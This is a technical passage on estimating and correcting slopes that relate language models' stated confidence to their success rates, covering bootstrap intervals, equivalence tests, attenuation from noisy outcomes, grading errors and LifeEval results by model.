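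Stated confidences of exactly 0 or 1 break the logistic fit, since their log odds are infinite. Analysts often replace them with slightly less extreme values, but the choice of value can greatly change β. Suppose a model states 0.7 on half its answers, of which 60% are right, and 1 on the other half, of which 80% are right. Replacing 1 with 0.95 gives a β of 0.47, while 0.99 gives 0.26 and 0.999 gives 0.16. A straight-line fit needs no replacement and gives a slope of 0.67. Dropping the answers marked 1 would be worse than replacing the value, because it would discard half the data and all of the model's most confident claims. Anyone who reports β should give the replacement value and show how the slope changes with another one.

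The prompt can prevent confidences of exactly 0 or 1. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) showed the model its own answer in a separate call and asked it to choose one of ten labels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", which stand for probabilities of 0.05, 0.15 and so on to 0.95. By contrast, Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?*, asked for a number c from 1 to 10 and converted it with (c − 1)/9, which turns every 10 into a confidence of exactly 1.

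A ceiling affects the two slopes differently. Before fine-tuning, Cacioli's Gemma model gave near-maximum confidence on 97.7% of 1,000 test questions and got 57.2% right. Suppose it had given a confidence of 1 on all 977 of those answers and 0 on the other 23, which were all wrong. Even in this most favourable case, mean confidence would be only 0.05 higher on right answers than on wrong ones. A model that almost always writes the same number has a responsiveness slope near zero, and the data can establish this quite precisely.

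The recalibration slope, however, depends almost entirely on the 23 exceptions. The share of correct answers among those 23 has a standard error of about 0.10. If the model's average confidence were 20 percentage points lower on those answers than on the rest, the slope would have a standard error of about 0.5, and a few lucky guesses could move it from 1 to 0.5.

Changing the confidence scale can change a slope without any change in the model's knowledge. Dai and Wang also tried a scale from 60 to 100, with 60 meaning no confidence, and converted the replies to a range from 0 to 1. On that scale, a 90 becomes 0.75, and the difference between 90 and 95 becomes 0.125 instead of 0.05. A model that wrote the same numbers as before would have a responsiveness slope 2.5 times as large. The models' replies still clustered near the top of the new scale. The conversion produces a score rather than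 a probability, so a calibration slope needs a prompt that asks for the chance of being right.

A finer confidence scale does not help much either. In Dai and Wang's comparison, every model had higher metacognitive efficiency on a scale from 0 to 20 than on the usual scale from 0 to 100. Metacognitive efficiency compares how well a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones with how well the model does the task. On the coarser scale, it rose from 0.92 to 0.95 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.82 to 0.89 for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. This improvement in discrimination does not necessarily bring the slope closer to 1.

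Researchers with access to a model's internal probabilities can get confidence values that aren't limited to round numbers. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) records the probability that the model assigns to each possible reply from 0% to 100%. Averaging the replies, weighted by these probabilities, gives a finer-grained value than the single number the model would have written, but this average is no longer strictly the model's stated confidence.

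### Attempts, items, benchmarks and models

The data points in a regression can be single attempts, items averaged over attempts, bins of answers with similar confidence, whole benchmarks or whole models. The slope can differ greatly depending on which is used. For example, two models, G and H, might each answer three items from an easy benchmark and three from a hard one.

| | Confidence on easy benchmark (success rates 0.7, 0.8, 0.9) | Confidence on hard benchmark (success rates 0.2, 0.3, 0.4) | Responsiveness slope within each benchmark | Slope across all six items |
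|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model G | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0 | 0.54 |
| Model H | 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 | 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 | 1 | 0.10 |

Model G recognises which benchmark a question comes from and nothing else, yet pooling gives it a respectable slope. Model H's confidence moves one for one with success within each benchmark, but pooling hides almost all of this because its average confidence is the same on both. The pooled slope is a weighted average,

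w · (slope between benchmark averages) + (1 − w) · (slope within benchmarks),

where w is the share of the variance in success rates that lies between benchmarks. Here w is 0.90. The slope between benchmark averages is 0.6 for Model G and 0 for Model H, so the pooled slopes are close to those values.

The pooled slope is valid for a user who will send the model both kinds of question in the same proportions, but someone with only one kind needs the slope within the matching benchmark. Researchers can report each benchmark separately, or fit one slope with a separate intercept for each benchmark. A multilevel model lets both the intercept and the slope vary between groups. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) fits such a model to data from people who judged images of cells, with a separate intercept and slope for each participant.

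A slope fitted across models describes differences between them, so a user of one model can't infer from it whether a more confident answer is more likely to be right. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, asked six models to match three handwritten exam answers to their writers' ages and sexes. Claude Fable 5 was right 94% of the time with a mean confidence of 67%, while DeepSeek V4 was right 23% of the time with a mean confidence of 88%. A line through all six models' averages has a responsiveness slope of −0.19. Within five of the six models, confidence had no correlation or a negative one with correctness, though this may not hold for other texts because the test used only three. *MisleadQA* (2026) avoids mixing differences between models with differences within them by computing each model's results separately and then averaging them with equal weight.

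Fitting an unweighted line to binned answers can give bins with few answers too much influence on the slope. Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues had seven models grade student answers, and collected both stated confidence and confidence derived from the models' internal probabilities. Across both measures, 86% of the values were above 0.8 and only 0.62% were below 0.2. If a researcher sorted these values into ten bins of equal width and fitted an unweighted line, the two lowest bins would supply a fifth of the points from less than 1% of the values. Weighting each bin by its number of answers fixes this. Bins with equal numbers of answers are a common alternative, but a model that writes 100 on 68.4% of questions would fill more than six of the ten bins with the same value.

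### Putting an interval on the slope

A fitted slope depends on which questions are in the test, and bootstrapping estimates how much it would vary with a different set. The researcher draws questions at random from the test, with replacement, until the sample is as large as the original test, and keeps every attempt at each question drawn. The researcher then refits the line and repeats the procedure, often 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the resulting slopes gives a 95% interval.

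The bootstrap should resample whole questions rather than single attempts, because ten attempts at one question are not independent. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) notes that a bootstrap over correlated rows understates the variance, as an ordinary row-by-row test does. In the extreme case where a model gives the same answer with the same confidence all ten times, treating the attempts as independent makes the interval too narrow by a factor of about 3.2, the square root of ten.

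Questions can also be related. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives the examples of reading tests with several questions on each passage and benchmarks that translate one question into many languages. In those cases the researcher should resample whole passages or whole sets of translations. When *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) resampled 200 groups of related comparisons instead of 1,200 single comparisons, the intervals widened by 11% to 27%.

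Small samples give very wide confidence intervals for the slope. *First-Trimester Gestational Diabetes Mellitus Risk Prediction with Machine Learning Techniques* reports a logistic slope of 0.56 from 160 pregnancies, 23 of them with diabetes. The 95% interval runs from 0.11 to 1.09, which includes both a perfect slope of 1 and a very poor one. A slope estimated from a language model's answers to 160 questions, 137 of them correct, would have a similarly wide interval.

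The bootstrap can become unreliable with few questions and rare outcomes. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) resampled 20 items to test a logistic coefficient for harmful replies. The ordinary test gave a p-value of 0.025 and the bootstrap gave 0.18, even though 99.5% of the resamples agreed on the coefficient's sign. A few resamples had hardly any variation in the outcome, which made their standard errors erratic. Bootstrap tests of β could have the same problem when a model almost never fails.

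### Showing that a slope is near zero

A small enough test will produce an interval that includes zero for almost any model, so such an interval does not show that the slope is zero. To support the claim that confidence does not vary with success, a researcher needs an equivalence test. The researcher first sets a margin, the largest slope in either direction that would still count as negligible. If the 90% interval lies entirely between the negative and positive values of that margin, the slope passes two one-sided tests at the 5% level.

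Wu and Xiao (2026) provide a template in *Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight*, though they study how models use patient data, not stated confidence. They gave language models pairs of simulated patients and measured how much certain fields, such as neighbourhood, affected which patient the models chose to treat first. They then made those fields more predictive of illness in four steps. A statistical learner given the same examples increased its reliance on the fields from 0 to 23 percentage points. Wu and Xiao regressed each model's reliance on the learner's. A slope of 1 means the model adjusts as much as the learner, and a slope of 0 means it doesn't adjust at all.

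Wu and Xiao computed the interval by resampling patient pairs 5,000 times. Every model had seen the same pairs at every step, so they applied each resample to all models at once. The average slope for three models was 0.05, with a 90% interval from −0.04 to 0.13. This interval lies inside their margin of ±0.15, which corresponds to about 3.5 percentage points of reliance across the tested range. They chose the margin after collecting the data, so they present the comparison as descriptive rather than as a formal test. They measured a fourth model, GPT-5.6 Terra, twice and averaged the replies. Its slope was 0.28, with an interval from 0.05 to 0.53, which is well below 1 but can't be counted as near zero.

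In a study of stated confidence, a margin of ±0.15 on the slope would let confidence move by up to nine percentage points as the success rate goes from 0.2 to 0.8. The researcher should decide before seeing the data whether nine points is small enough to ignore. The test can succeed only if the chosen items vary enough in success rate. With the 100 items from the start of this section and success rates with a standard deviation of 0.3, the 90% interval extends about 0.05 either side of the estimate, so an estimated slope of 0.05 would pass easily. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the interval extends 0.16 either side, so even an estimate of zero would fail.

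## How does noise in the measured outcome change the slope, and how is it corrected?

A model can pass an equivalence test for a near-zero slope only because its success rates were poorly measured. Suppose a researcher asks a model 400 questions once each, regresses its stated confidence on the 0/1 outcomes, and gets a slope of 0.10 with a 90% interval from 0.08 to 0.13. That interval lies inside an equivalence margin of ±0.15, so the model's confidence seems to barely respond to its chance of answering correctly. Yet the true slope could be 0.5, because one attempt per question measures the success rate so noisily that it can shrink the estimated slope by four-fifths.

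### Luck on the horizontal axis

Let p̂ be the share of k attempts at an item that the model gets right. It equals the true success rate plus an error,

p̂ = p + e,

where e is the luck of those particular attempts. If the attempts are independent, e has a mean of zero and a variance of p(1 − p)/k. Assume for now that this luck is unrelated to the confidence the model states. Then e drops out of the covariance, so Cov(C, p̂) = Cov(C, p), but it adds to the variance:

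Var(p̂) = Var(p) + the mean of p(1 − p)/k.

The responsiveness slope is the covariance divided by this variance. The numerator stays the same and the denominator grows, which gives

observed slope = true slope × Var(p)/Var(p̂).

Statisticians call this shrinkage attenuation, and they call the ratio Var(p)/Var(p̂) the reliability of the measured success rates. It is the share of the variance in p̂ that reflects real differences between items. Dividing by it undoes the shrinkage:

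corrected slope = observed slope / reliability.

For example, a model might have a true slope of 0.5 on a set of items with a mean success rate of 0.6 and a Var(p) of 0.05. The mean of p(1 − p) is then 0.6 × 0.4 − 0.05 = 0.19, so the noise variance is 0.19/k.

| Attempts per item (k) | Noise variance | Var(p̂) | Reliability | Observed slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
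| 5 | 0.038 | 0.088 | 0.57 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 0.019 | 0.069 | 0.72 | 0.36 |
| 100 | 0.0019 | 0.0519 | 0.96 | 0.48 |

The items at the extremes show why this happens. Of the items that the model gets right five times out of five, some are ones it always gets right, and on others it is usually right and was lucky. If the success rates in this example follow a beta distribution (a standard family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1), items with a perfect score have an average true success rate of 0.83. The regression therefore compares the model's confidence with a measured rate of 1, although that confidence follows the true rate, which averages 0.83.

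Adding questions doesn't correct the slope. With 40,000 questions and one attempt at each, the interval would be much narrower but still centred on 0.10.

Attenuation can also make a hard-easy effect appear where none exists. A model whose confidence moved one for one with its success rate would have an observed slope of 0.57 at five attempts per item. It would look overconfident on the items it happened to fail and underconfident on the ones it happened to get right.

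### Why the recalibration slope escapes

Random variation in the attempts does not affect Var(C), the denominator of the recalibration slope, so a straight-line fit gives the right slope on average even with one attempt per item. The noise scatters the points around the line and widens the slope's confidence interval. Suppose the model in the example has a confidence variance of 0.025, which makes its recalibration slope exactly 1. With 400 items, the standard error of that slope is about 0.15 with one attempt per item, 0.07 with ten and 0.05 with a hundred.

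Training methods can use the same fact. In *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, Li, Shung and Stadie (2026) trained models to predict, before answering, how often they would answer correctly from the available evidence. The training target was the share of correct answers in a sample of K attempts. They show that noise in this target does not bias the result, because the expected loss is still lowest when the model's confidence equals its true success rate.

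A logistic fit is also safe if it uses the 0/1 outcomes directly. Fitting a line to the log odds of p̂ can fail because the log odds are infinite for any item the model always gets right or always gets wrong.

Noise in the stated confidence does lower the recalibration slope, as it did for Model E, and this noise can be large. *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories* (2026) reports how much a model's confidence in the same question varied when the researchers asked for it repeatedly. For Claude, the average standard deviation was 0.021 on one set of exam questions, MMLU-Pro, and 0.127 on a harder set, GPQA. Dividing the slope by the reliability of the confidences would correct for this noise, but the uncorrected slope is the right one for a user interpreting a single stated number, because that number will be just as noisy as the ones in the study.

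### Estimating the noise from repeated attempts

The correction needs the noise variance, which depends on the unknown true success rates. Repeated attempts provide an estimate, because an item on which the model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails reveals its own noise. The natural guess, p̂(1 − p̂)/k, is slightly too small on average, since p̂ fits the observed attempts better than p does. Dividing by k − 1 instead removes the bias:

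noise variance = the mean over items of p̂(1 − p̂)/(k − 1).

An item with four successes in five attempts contributes 0.8 × 0.2/4, or 0.04. An item with three successes contributes 0.06, and an item with five contributes 0. In the worked example, the average would be about 0.038. Subtracting that from the measured variance of 0.088 leaves 0.05 for Var(p). The reliability is therefore 0.05/0.088, or 0.57, and the corrected slope is 0.28/0.57, or 0.5.

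With k = 1, the formula gives 0/0. No other formula can solve this, because one attempt per question isn't enough data to separate noise from real differences between questions. If a model gets 60% of its questions right on one attempt each, its success rate might be 0.6 on every question, or it might be 1 on 60% of them and 0 on the rest. The outcomes look the same in both cases, with a variance of 0.24, but that variance is all noise in the first case and all real differences in the second.

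Attenuation also explains Model C's low Yates slope, which is the responsiveness slope at k = 1. The model's success rates have a variance of 0.06 and its 0/1 outcomes have a variance of 0.25, so the reliability is 0.06/0.25 = 0.24, and a true slope of 1 appears as 0.24.

A researcher who has only one attempt per item can go back and make further attempts at a random subset of the items. Two attempts at each are enough to estimate the variance of the success rates. The reliability must then match the number of attempts used in the regression. The Spearman–Brown formula converts the reliability of one attempt, R₁, into the reliability of k:

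R = k·R₁ / (1 + (k − 1)·R₁).

With R₁ = 0.208, this gives 0.57 for five attempts, as in the table.

Single attempts are more reliable when a model either nearly always solves a problem or nearly always fails it. In *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) sampled repeated answers from three models on the 500 competition-style mathematics problems in MATH-500. They report that the mean squared error between the outcome of one attempt and the problem's success rate was 0.037 for Olmo 3 7B, 0.054 for Qwen3 8B and 0.027 for gpt-oss-20b. Given the models' average accuracies of 90%, 84% and 93%, these errors imply single-attempt reliabilities of 0.60, 0.60 and 0.56. A slope fitted to one attempt per problem would therefore be 40% to 44% too small. With ten attempts per problem, the reliability would be about 0.93 or 0.94.

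Yang and colleagues used 100 attempts per question, where earlier work had used 50. They chose 100 to balance cost and reliability, and found diminishing returns beyond it. At a success rate of 0.5, the standard error of p̂ is 0.07 after 50 attempts and 0.05 after 100. In the worked example, the reliability would be 0.93 with 50 attempts and 0.96 with 100.

Many attempts per item make sense when a researcher needs an accurate success rate for each one, but for estimating a slope it is usually better to spread the attempts over more items and correct the result. With 4,000 attempts in all, the corrected slope in the worked example has a standard error of roughly 0.04 with ten attempts at each of 400 items, and 0.08 with a hundred at each of 40.

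### Splitting the attempts in two

Another method avoids the noise formula altogether. The researcher divides the attempts at each item into two halves and computes a success rate from each, p̂₁ and p̂₂. The luck in one half is unrelated to the luck in the other, so only real differences between items make the two rates rise and fall together. This means that Cov(p̂₁, p̂₂) = Var(p), and

corrected slope = Cov(C, p̂₂) / Cov(p̂₁, p̂₂).

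In the worked example with ten attempts split five and five, the numerator is 0.025 and the denominator is 0.05, so the slope is 0.5. The split is arbitrary, so it is better to repeat it many times and average the covariances before dividing. When every item has the same number of attempts, this gives almost the same slope as subtracting the noise variance.

*Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) uses such a split to compare models' ratings with survey averages from many societies. Sampling noise exaggerates the differences between societies in the survey, so the study splits the respondents in two and keeps only the variation that both halves share. About a fifth of the variance between societies was noise. The study also corrects for noise in the models' ratings, and has to drop a scenario when a model rates it the same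 for every society. Correcting a slope of stated confidence requires only the reliability of the success rates, so a model that always states the same confidence stays in the data with a slope of 0.

Splitting a model's attempts in half can also show whether noise could explain a weak result. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) measured how much irrelevant text in the prompt changed a model's accuracy on each question, using 20 attempts with the text and 20 without. The changes were almost uncorrelated between models, but on MMLU-Pro, the changes computed from random halves of the same model's attempts correlated at 0.73 on average. The paper calculates from these figures that a true correlation of 0.30 between models would still have appeared as at least 0.22, so noise alone can't explain the near-zero correlations.

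All these methods assume that repeated attempts sample the success rate the researcher wants to measure. Repeating a single prompt measures success only on that prompt, so a researcher who wants the success rate across different wordings should vary the wording too. Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions with several instruction wordings and orders of the answer options. For every model, a single combination measured question difficulty with a reliability of at most 0.65. Rerunning the same prompt would not have revealed this, because their scoring method always gives the same answer to the same prompt.

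### Confidence in a question and confidence in an answer

The corrections so far assume that luck in the attempts is unrelated to the stated confidence. Whether this holds depends on what the confidence refers to. Yang and colleagues distinguish "response calibration", which compares confidence with the correctness of one answer, from "capability calibration", which compares confidence with the model's success rate on the question.

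Yang and colleagues show that the Brier score measured against single answers exceeds the one measured against success rates by the average variance of the outcomes:

mean of (C − Z)² = mean of (C − p)² + mean of p(1 − p).

If a model solves a problem 70% of the time and always states a confidence of 0.7, the average squared gap between its confidence and its success rate is 0, but the average rises to 0.21 when confidence is compared with single answers, each scored 1 if correct and 0 if wrong.

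Yang and colleagues measured models' confidence in a question by asking "How likely are you to answer the question correctly?" without showing them an answer. The attempts used for scoring were separate, so chance variation in their results could not have influenced the stated confidence, and the correction for attenuation would be valid.

The assumption can fail if a model states its confidence after answering and the researcher scores that same answer. A calculation that went badly may lower the model's confidence on that attempt. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) takes pairs of answers to the same question, one right and one wrong, and measures how often the right one has the higher confidence. The more confident answer was right more often when the gap in confidence was larger.

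Higher confidence in right answers than in wrong answers to the same item inflates the corrected slope. In the worked example, suppose this difference averages 0.10. With one attempt per item, it adds 0.10 × 0.19 to the covariance, raising it from 0.025 to 0.044. Dividing by a Var(p) of 0.05 gives a corrected slope of 0.88, even though the model's average confidence on an item rises by only 0.5 points for each point of success. If the difference were 0.20, the corrected slope would be 1.26. With ten attempts and a difference of 0.10, it would be 0.54, because each answer then has only a small effect on its item's success rate.

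The remedy is to take the confidence from some attempts and the success rate from others. But to test whether confidence identifies the right answers, researchers should pair each answer's confidence with that answer's own outcome and leave out the correction, because the outcome is then exactly what the confidence is supposed to predict and not a noisy measure of something else.

The problem may be small for many models. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* found no clear general difference between models' confidence in their correct and incorrect answers. If correct and incorrect answers to different questions get similar confidence, correct and incorrect answers to the same question probably do too.

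### Grading errors

Even unlimited attempts can't remove errors made in scoring the answers. Let sensitivity be the probability that the grader marks a right answer as right, and specificity the probability that it marks a wrong answer as wrong. If the grader makes its mistakes afresh on each attempt, at the same rates for every item, the measured success rate settles at

q = (1 − specificity) + J · p, where J = sensitivity + specificity − 1.

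This is a straight line in p, so Cov(C, q) is J times Cov(C, p), and Var(q) is J² times Var(p). It follows that

measured recalibration slope = J × true recalibration slope,

measured responsiveness slope = true responsiveness slope / J.

With a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.90, J is 0.85. A recalibration slope of 1 becomes 0.85, and a responsiveness slope of 0.5 becomes 0.59. The responsiveness slope rises because the errors narrow the range of measured success rates on the horizontal axis, while the range of confidence stays the same.

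The researcher would get the slope of 0.59 with a very large number of attempts, or after correcting for attenuation. With one attempt and no correction, the same grading errors lower the observed slope from 0.10 to 0.09, because they also add noise to the outcomes. A researcher therefore can't tell whether grading errors have raised or lowered a responsiveness slope without knowing whether it has been corrected.

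Mislabelled outcomes have shrunk a slope in economic data. In *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement*, Wang, Deng and Yang (2026) used a regression to predict the US central bank's stance, labelled from sentences in its meeting minutes, from the change in consumer prices. The slope was 0.0855 with human labels and 0.0477 with labels from GPT-5-nano. Keeping only the labels for which the model stated a confidence above 90 reduced it further, to 0.0261. If the mistakes had been independent of confidence, this filter should not have lowered the slope, so the simple formula with J would not have corrected it.

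Graders can also err at different rates in different conditions. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, checked an automatic scorer that looked for unsupported claims in models' replies about things that don't exist. The scorer agreed with reference labels from a second language model on 92.4% of 288 replies. But its false-positive rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% across six ways of prompting the models, and the counts imply a J of about 0.67 for two of them and 0.96 for another. Each had only 48 replies, so these values are imprecise.

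Crayton tried the standard correction, which recovers p from q using the estimated sensitivity and specificity. It changed the difference between two prompts from 11.3 percentage points to 3.2, with a 95% interval from −14.6 to 19.7. When the reference model directly regraded matched replies, the difference was 7.0 points, with an interval from 2.1 to 11.8. A correction for J can also add more uncertainty than the bias it removes, unless the researcher has regraded a large sample.

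Neither the noise formula nor splitting the attempts corrects an error that is fixed to an item, such as a wrong answer key. The model may solve the problem every time and be marked wrong every time. The item's measured success rate is then 0 with no variation between attempts, so the formula gives a noise variance of 0. Splitting the attempts fails because both halves contain the same error.

A few wrong answer keys can lower the responsiveness slope substantially. If 5% of the keys in the worked example are wrong, chosen at random, and the model never matches a wrong key, the variance of the measured rates rises from 0.05 to 0.065 even with unlimited attempts. The responsiveness slope drops from 0.5 to 0.37, while the recalibration slope drops by only 5%. The only way to correct this is to check the keys, and the items most worth checking are those on which the model is confident and always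 fails.

Models may also be less confident on flawed items. *HLE-Verified* (2026) repaired faulty questions in *Humanity's Last Exam* and asked models for their confidence before and after. Average confidence rose by 1.83 to 11.08 points after the repairs. If the model in the example were ten points less confident on the 5% of items it can't get right, its slope would be 0.41 instead of 0.37. Lower confidence on a broken question is reasonable, but a researcher could easily mistake it for sensitivity to difficulty.

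### When the correction misleads

Dividing by a reliability is safe when the reliability is high and precisely known, but when it is low, a small error in the estimate can greatly change the result. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) compares language models' judgments with human workers' ratings, averaged by occupation. These averages had an estimated reliability of 0.093, so correcting a slope for it would have multiplied the slope by about 11. Given the reported uncertainty in the reliability, the multiplier could be anywhere from 6 to 50. The study uses the reliability only to indicate how high a correlation with such noisy ratings could be, and does not correct its results.

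The textbook correction for noise divides a correlation by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities, but Li and Ni show that it can fail badly. They correlated two measures of how hard an image is for a neural network to learn, separately for each of 100 classes of images and with two training runs per measure. In 70 of the classes, the corrected correlation was larger than 1 in absolute value, which is impossible for a true correlation, and the largest was 24,000. Li and Ni also prove that the correction has infinite mean squared error, even when the correlation and the reliabilities come from separate training runs. This is because an estimated reliability can be arbitrarily close to zero, which makes the corrected correlation arbitrarily large. The risk is greatest when there are few items and reliability is low.

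Their alternative is to correct the correlation only if both measures pass an F-test, which compares the differences between items with the differences between repeated measurements of the same item. If either measure fails at the 10% level, the researcher reports the uncorrected correlation and says that it is uncorrected. If both pass, the researcher divides by the upper confidence bounds of the reliabilities instead of the estimates, to keep the correction cautious.

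In simulations with 50 items and a true reliability of 0.2, the rule made no correction 87% of the time, and its error was about the same as without any correction. With 500 items, it made no correction only 12% of the time and cut the mean squared error from 0.105 to 0.048. A less cautious method did better when the true correlation was strong. At a true correlation of 0.8 with 50 items, that method's error was 0.29, compared with 0.42 for the rule and 0.43 without correction.

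Li and Ni wrote the rule for correlations, so it has to be adapted for a responsiveness slope. The slope correction uses only the reliability of the success rates, and it doesn't take a square root, which would make the correction smaller. In the worked example with 100 items and five attempts each, the estimated reliability of 0.57 would pass the test easily. Its upper bound is about 0.65, so the rule would give a slope of 0.44, compared with 0.50 from the plain correction and 0.28 with no correction.

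The upper bound also assumes that every item is equally noisy. This is false for success rates, because the variance of a pass/fail outcome, p(1 − p), is largest when the success rate p is 0.5 and zero when p is 0 or 1. Li and Ni's rule therefore checks whether noise rises or falls with an item's average. If the relationship is strong, the rule computes a second bound by resampling the items and uses the larger of the two. An easy benchmark would probably trigger the second bound, because the items with the highest success rates have the least noise.

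A slope above 1 is not an obvious warning in the way a correlation above 1 is, because a model that states only 0 or 1 can really have such a slope. A corrected slope of 1.3 could reflect a real overreaction to difficulty, an underestimated reliability, or confidence and outcomes taken from the same attempts. Capping slopes at 1 would hide the problem. Repeating the analysis with more attempts per item is a better check, because a real slope will stay the same.

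Underestimating reliability can reverse a conclusion, as a dispute about simulated personalities shows. *From Five Dimensions to Many* (2025) gave language models a person's answers to one personality questionnaire and had them predict that person's answers to others. The correlations among the predicted answers were stronger than those in the human data, with a slope above 1. Correcting the human correlations for noise brought the slope close to 1.0, which suggested that the models had simply filtered out the noise in people's answers.

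Hsu, Chou and Chen (2026), in *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, ran a similar test with data from 272 Taiwanese students and reached a different conclusion. With reliabilities estimated from seven full questionnaires, the corrected slopes for models with at least 7 billion parameters stayed between 1.19 and 1.39. When they split the questionnaires into 16 shorter scales, the average corrected slope fell to 0.79. Some of those scales had only two questions, and their estimated reliabilities were as low as 0.30. Hsu and colleagues argue that these estimates were too low and made the correction too strong. Keeping only the five scales with reliabilities of at least 0.80 raised the average to 1.30. Those five scales also measure different traits from the other eleven, so reliability may not explain the whole change.

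The human correlations were on the horizontal axis of that analysis, so overcorrecting them stretched the axis and made the slope too small. In a study of stated confidence, underestimating the reliability would make the corrected responsiveness slope too large.

The interval needs correcting along with the slope. With one attempt per item, the observed slope from 400 questions is 0.10, with a standard error of 0.015. Dividing both by a reliability of 0.21 gives a slope of 0.50 with a standard error of 0.07. This makes the estimate less precise in absolute terms but does not change the strength of the evidence against a zero slope. The reliability is also an estimate, which adds uncertainty. The simplest way to include this uncertainty is to bootstrap the whole procedure, re-estimating the reliability in every resample. An equivalence test should use the resulting interval, which in this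 example would be far outside the margin of ±0.15.

### How common the correction is

Very few studies appear to correct a slope of stated confidence for attenuation. Keyword searches of arXiv found none, although there may be some in journal articles that are not on arXiv. The studies above that use reliabilities apply them to other quantities, such as correlations between questionnaires or differences between societies.

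Researchers studying stated confidence have dealt with the noise in other ways. Yang and colleagues reduced it by measuring success rates over many attempts, and another version of their paper adds an appendix on correcting the Brier score for error in those rates. Michael and colleagues avoided it in LifeEval by taking the chance of success from life tables. Many other studies report only calibration error and AUROC from single attempts, so they don't fit a responsiveness slope.

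Readers can often make the correction themselves. If a paper gives the number of attempts per item, the overall success rate m and the variance of the measured rates, then

noise variance = (m(1 − m) − Var(p̂)) / (k − 1).

For five attempts in the worked example, this is (0.24 − 0.088)/4, or 0.038, the same as before. It can't be calculated for a paper with only one attempt per item, and the responsiveness slope in such a paper is best read as a lower limit, provided that the grading is accurate and the confidence does not refer to the scored answer itself.

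## What slopes have been measured on question answering?

The eleven models tested on LifeEval, the life-expectancy test by Michael and colleagues, have slopes from about 0 to about 0.95. These slopes need no correction for noise, because the chance of success on each question comes from a life table.

### Life-expectancy questions with known chances

A LifeEval question gives a person's sex, an age the person has reached, and a radius of 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. The model guesses the person's age at death and states the probability that the guess is within that radius of the truth. Suppose the question is about an American man who has reached 25, the radius is 5 years, and the model guesses 78. Its chance of being right is the probability that such a man dies at an age from 73 to 83. Michael and colleagues calculated these probabilities from the US Social Security Administration's life tables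 for 2022, and asked each model 808 questions, once each.

Some questions are hard even for a perfect forecaster. A 1-year radius covers few people when the question gives only their sex, while a 20-year radius covers nearly every man who has already reached 80. The difficulty of a question is defined as 1 − M, where M is the chance that the best possible guess succeeds. M averages 56.8% over the test. For each model, the study regresses overconfidence on difficulty, and the coefficient, h, measures the hard-easy effect. An h of 0 means overconfidence is no greater on hard questions than on easy ones.

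The responsiveness slope is roughly 1 − h. To see why, write overconfidence on a question as C − p, where C is the stated confidence and p the chance of success of the model's actual guess. Then

h = Cov(C − p, 1 − M) / Var(1 − M) = (Cov(p, M) − Cov(C, M)) / Var(M).

A model's guess is usually a little worse than the best one, so p falls short of M. If this shortfall does not vary with difficulty, Cov(p, M) equals Var(M), and

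h = 1 − Cov(C, M) / Var(M).

The last term is the slope of confidence on the best achievable score. If the shortfall is the same on every question, p and M differ only by a constant, so the term equals the responsiveness slope.

The condition probably holds well enough for most of the models, because ten of them fell short of the best achievable score by an average of two to four percentage points. If the shortfall grows by g points for every point of M, the responsiveness slope becomes 1 − h/(1 − g). For example, if the shortfall were four points larger on the easiest questions than on the hardest, and M ranged over about 80 points, g would be 0.05. That would lower GPT-4o's slope from 0.40 to 0.36 and hardly change DeepSeek-R1's. The estimate for Llama 3.1 8B is less reliable, because its average shortfall was 8.4 points.

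| Model | Marketed as | h | Slope (1 − h) | Mean confidence | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 0.053 | 0.95 | 57.2% | 2.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Reasoning | 0.092 | 0.91 | 53.4% | −0.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Reasoning | 0.180 | 0.82 | 53.1% | −1.4 |
| OpenAI o3 | Reasoning | 0.189 | 0.81 | 54.1% | −0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Reasoning | 0.327 | 0.67 | 49.8% | −4.2 |
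| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Chat | 0.192 | 0.81 | 63.6% | 9.8 |
| GPT-4o | Chat | 0.604 | 0.40 | 59.8% | 5.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Chat | 0.782 | 0.22 | 63.7% | 10.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Chat | 0.874 | 0.13 | 72.0% | 18.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Chat | 0.941 | 0.06 | 59.9% | 11.5 |
| Claude Haiku 3 | Chat | 0.996 | 0.00 | 79.8% | 26.7 |

The reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before answering, have a mean h of 0.168, which corresponds to a slope of 0.83. The chat models have a mean h of 0.732, which corresponds to a slope of 0.27. Claude Haiku 3 stated about 80% confidence on average, and its confidence did not tend to rise as the questions got easier.

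The averages at the smallest and largest radii give a rough check on the regression slopes. From the 1-year radius to the 20-year radius, the models' mean confidence rose from 34.2% to 80.5%, while the true probability rose from 9.6% to 92.0%. The slope between these two points is 46.3/82.4, or 0.56, compared with an average of 0.52 for the eleven values of 1 − h. The two figures can differ because the regressions also use the two middle radii and the differences between ages. The models were overconfident by 24.6 points at the 1-year radius, where the questions were hardest, and underconfident by 11.5 points at the 20-year radius, where they were easiest.

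### What the high slopes have in common

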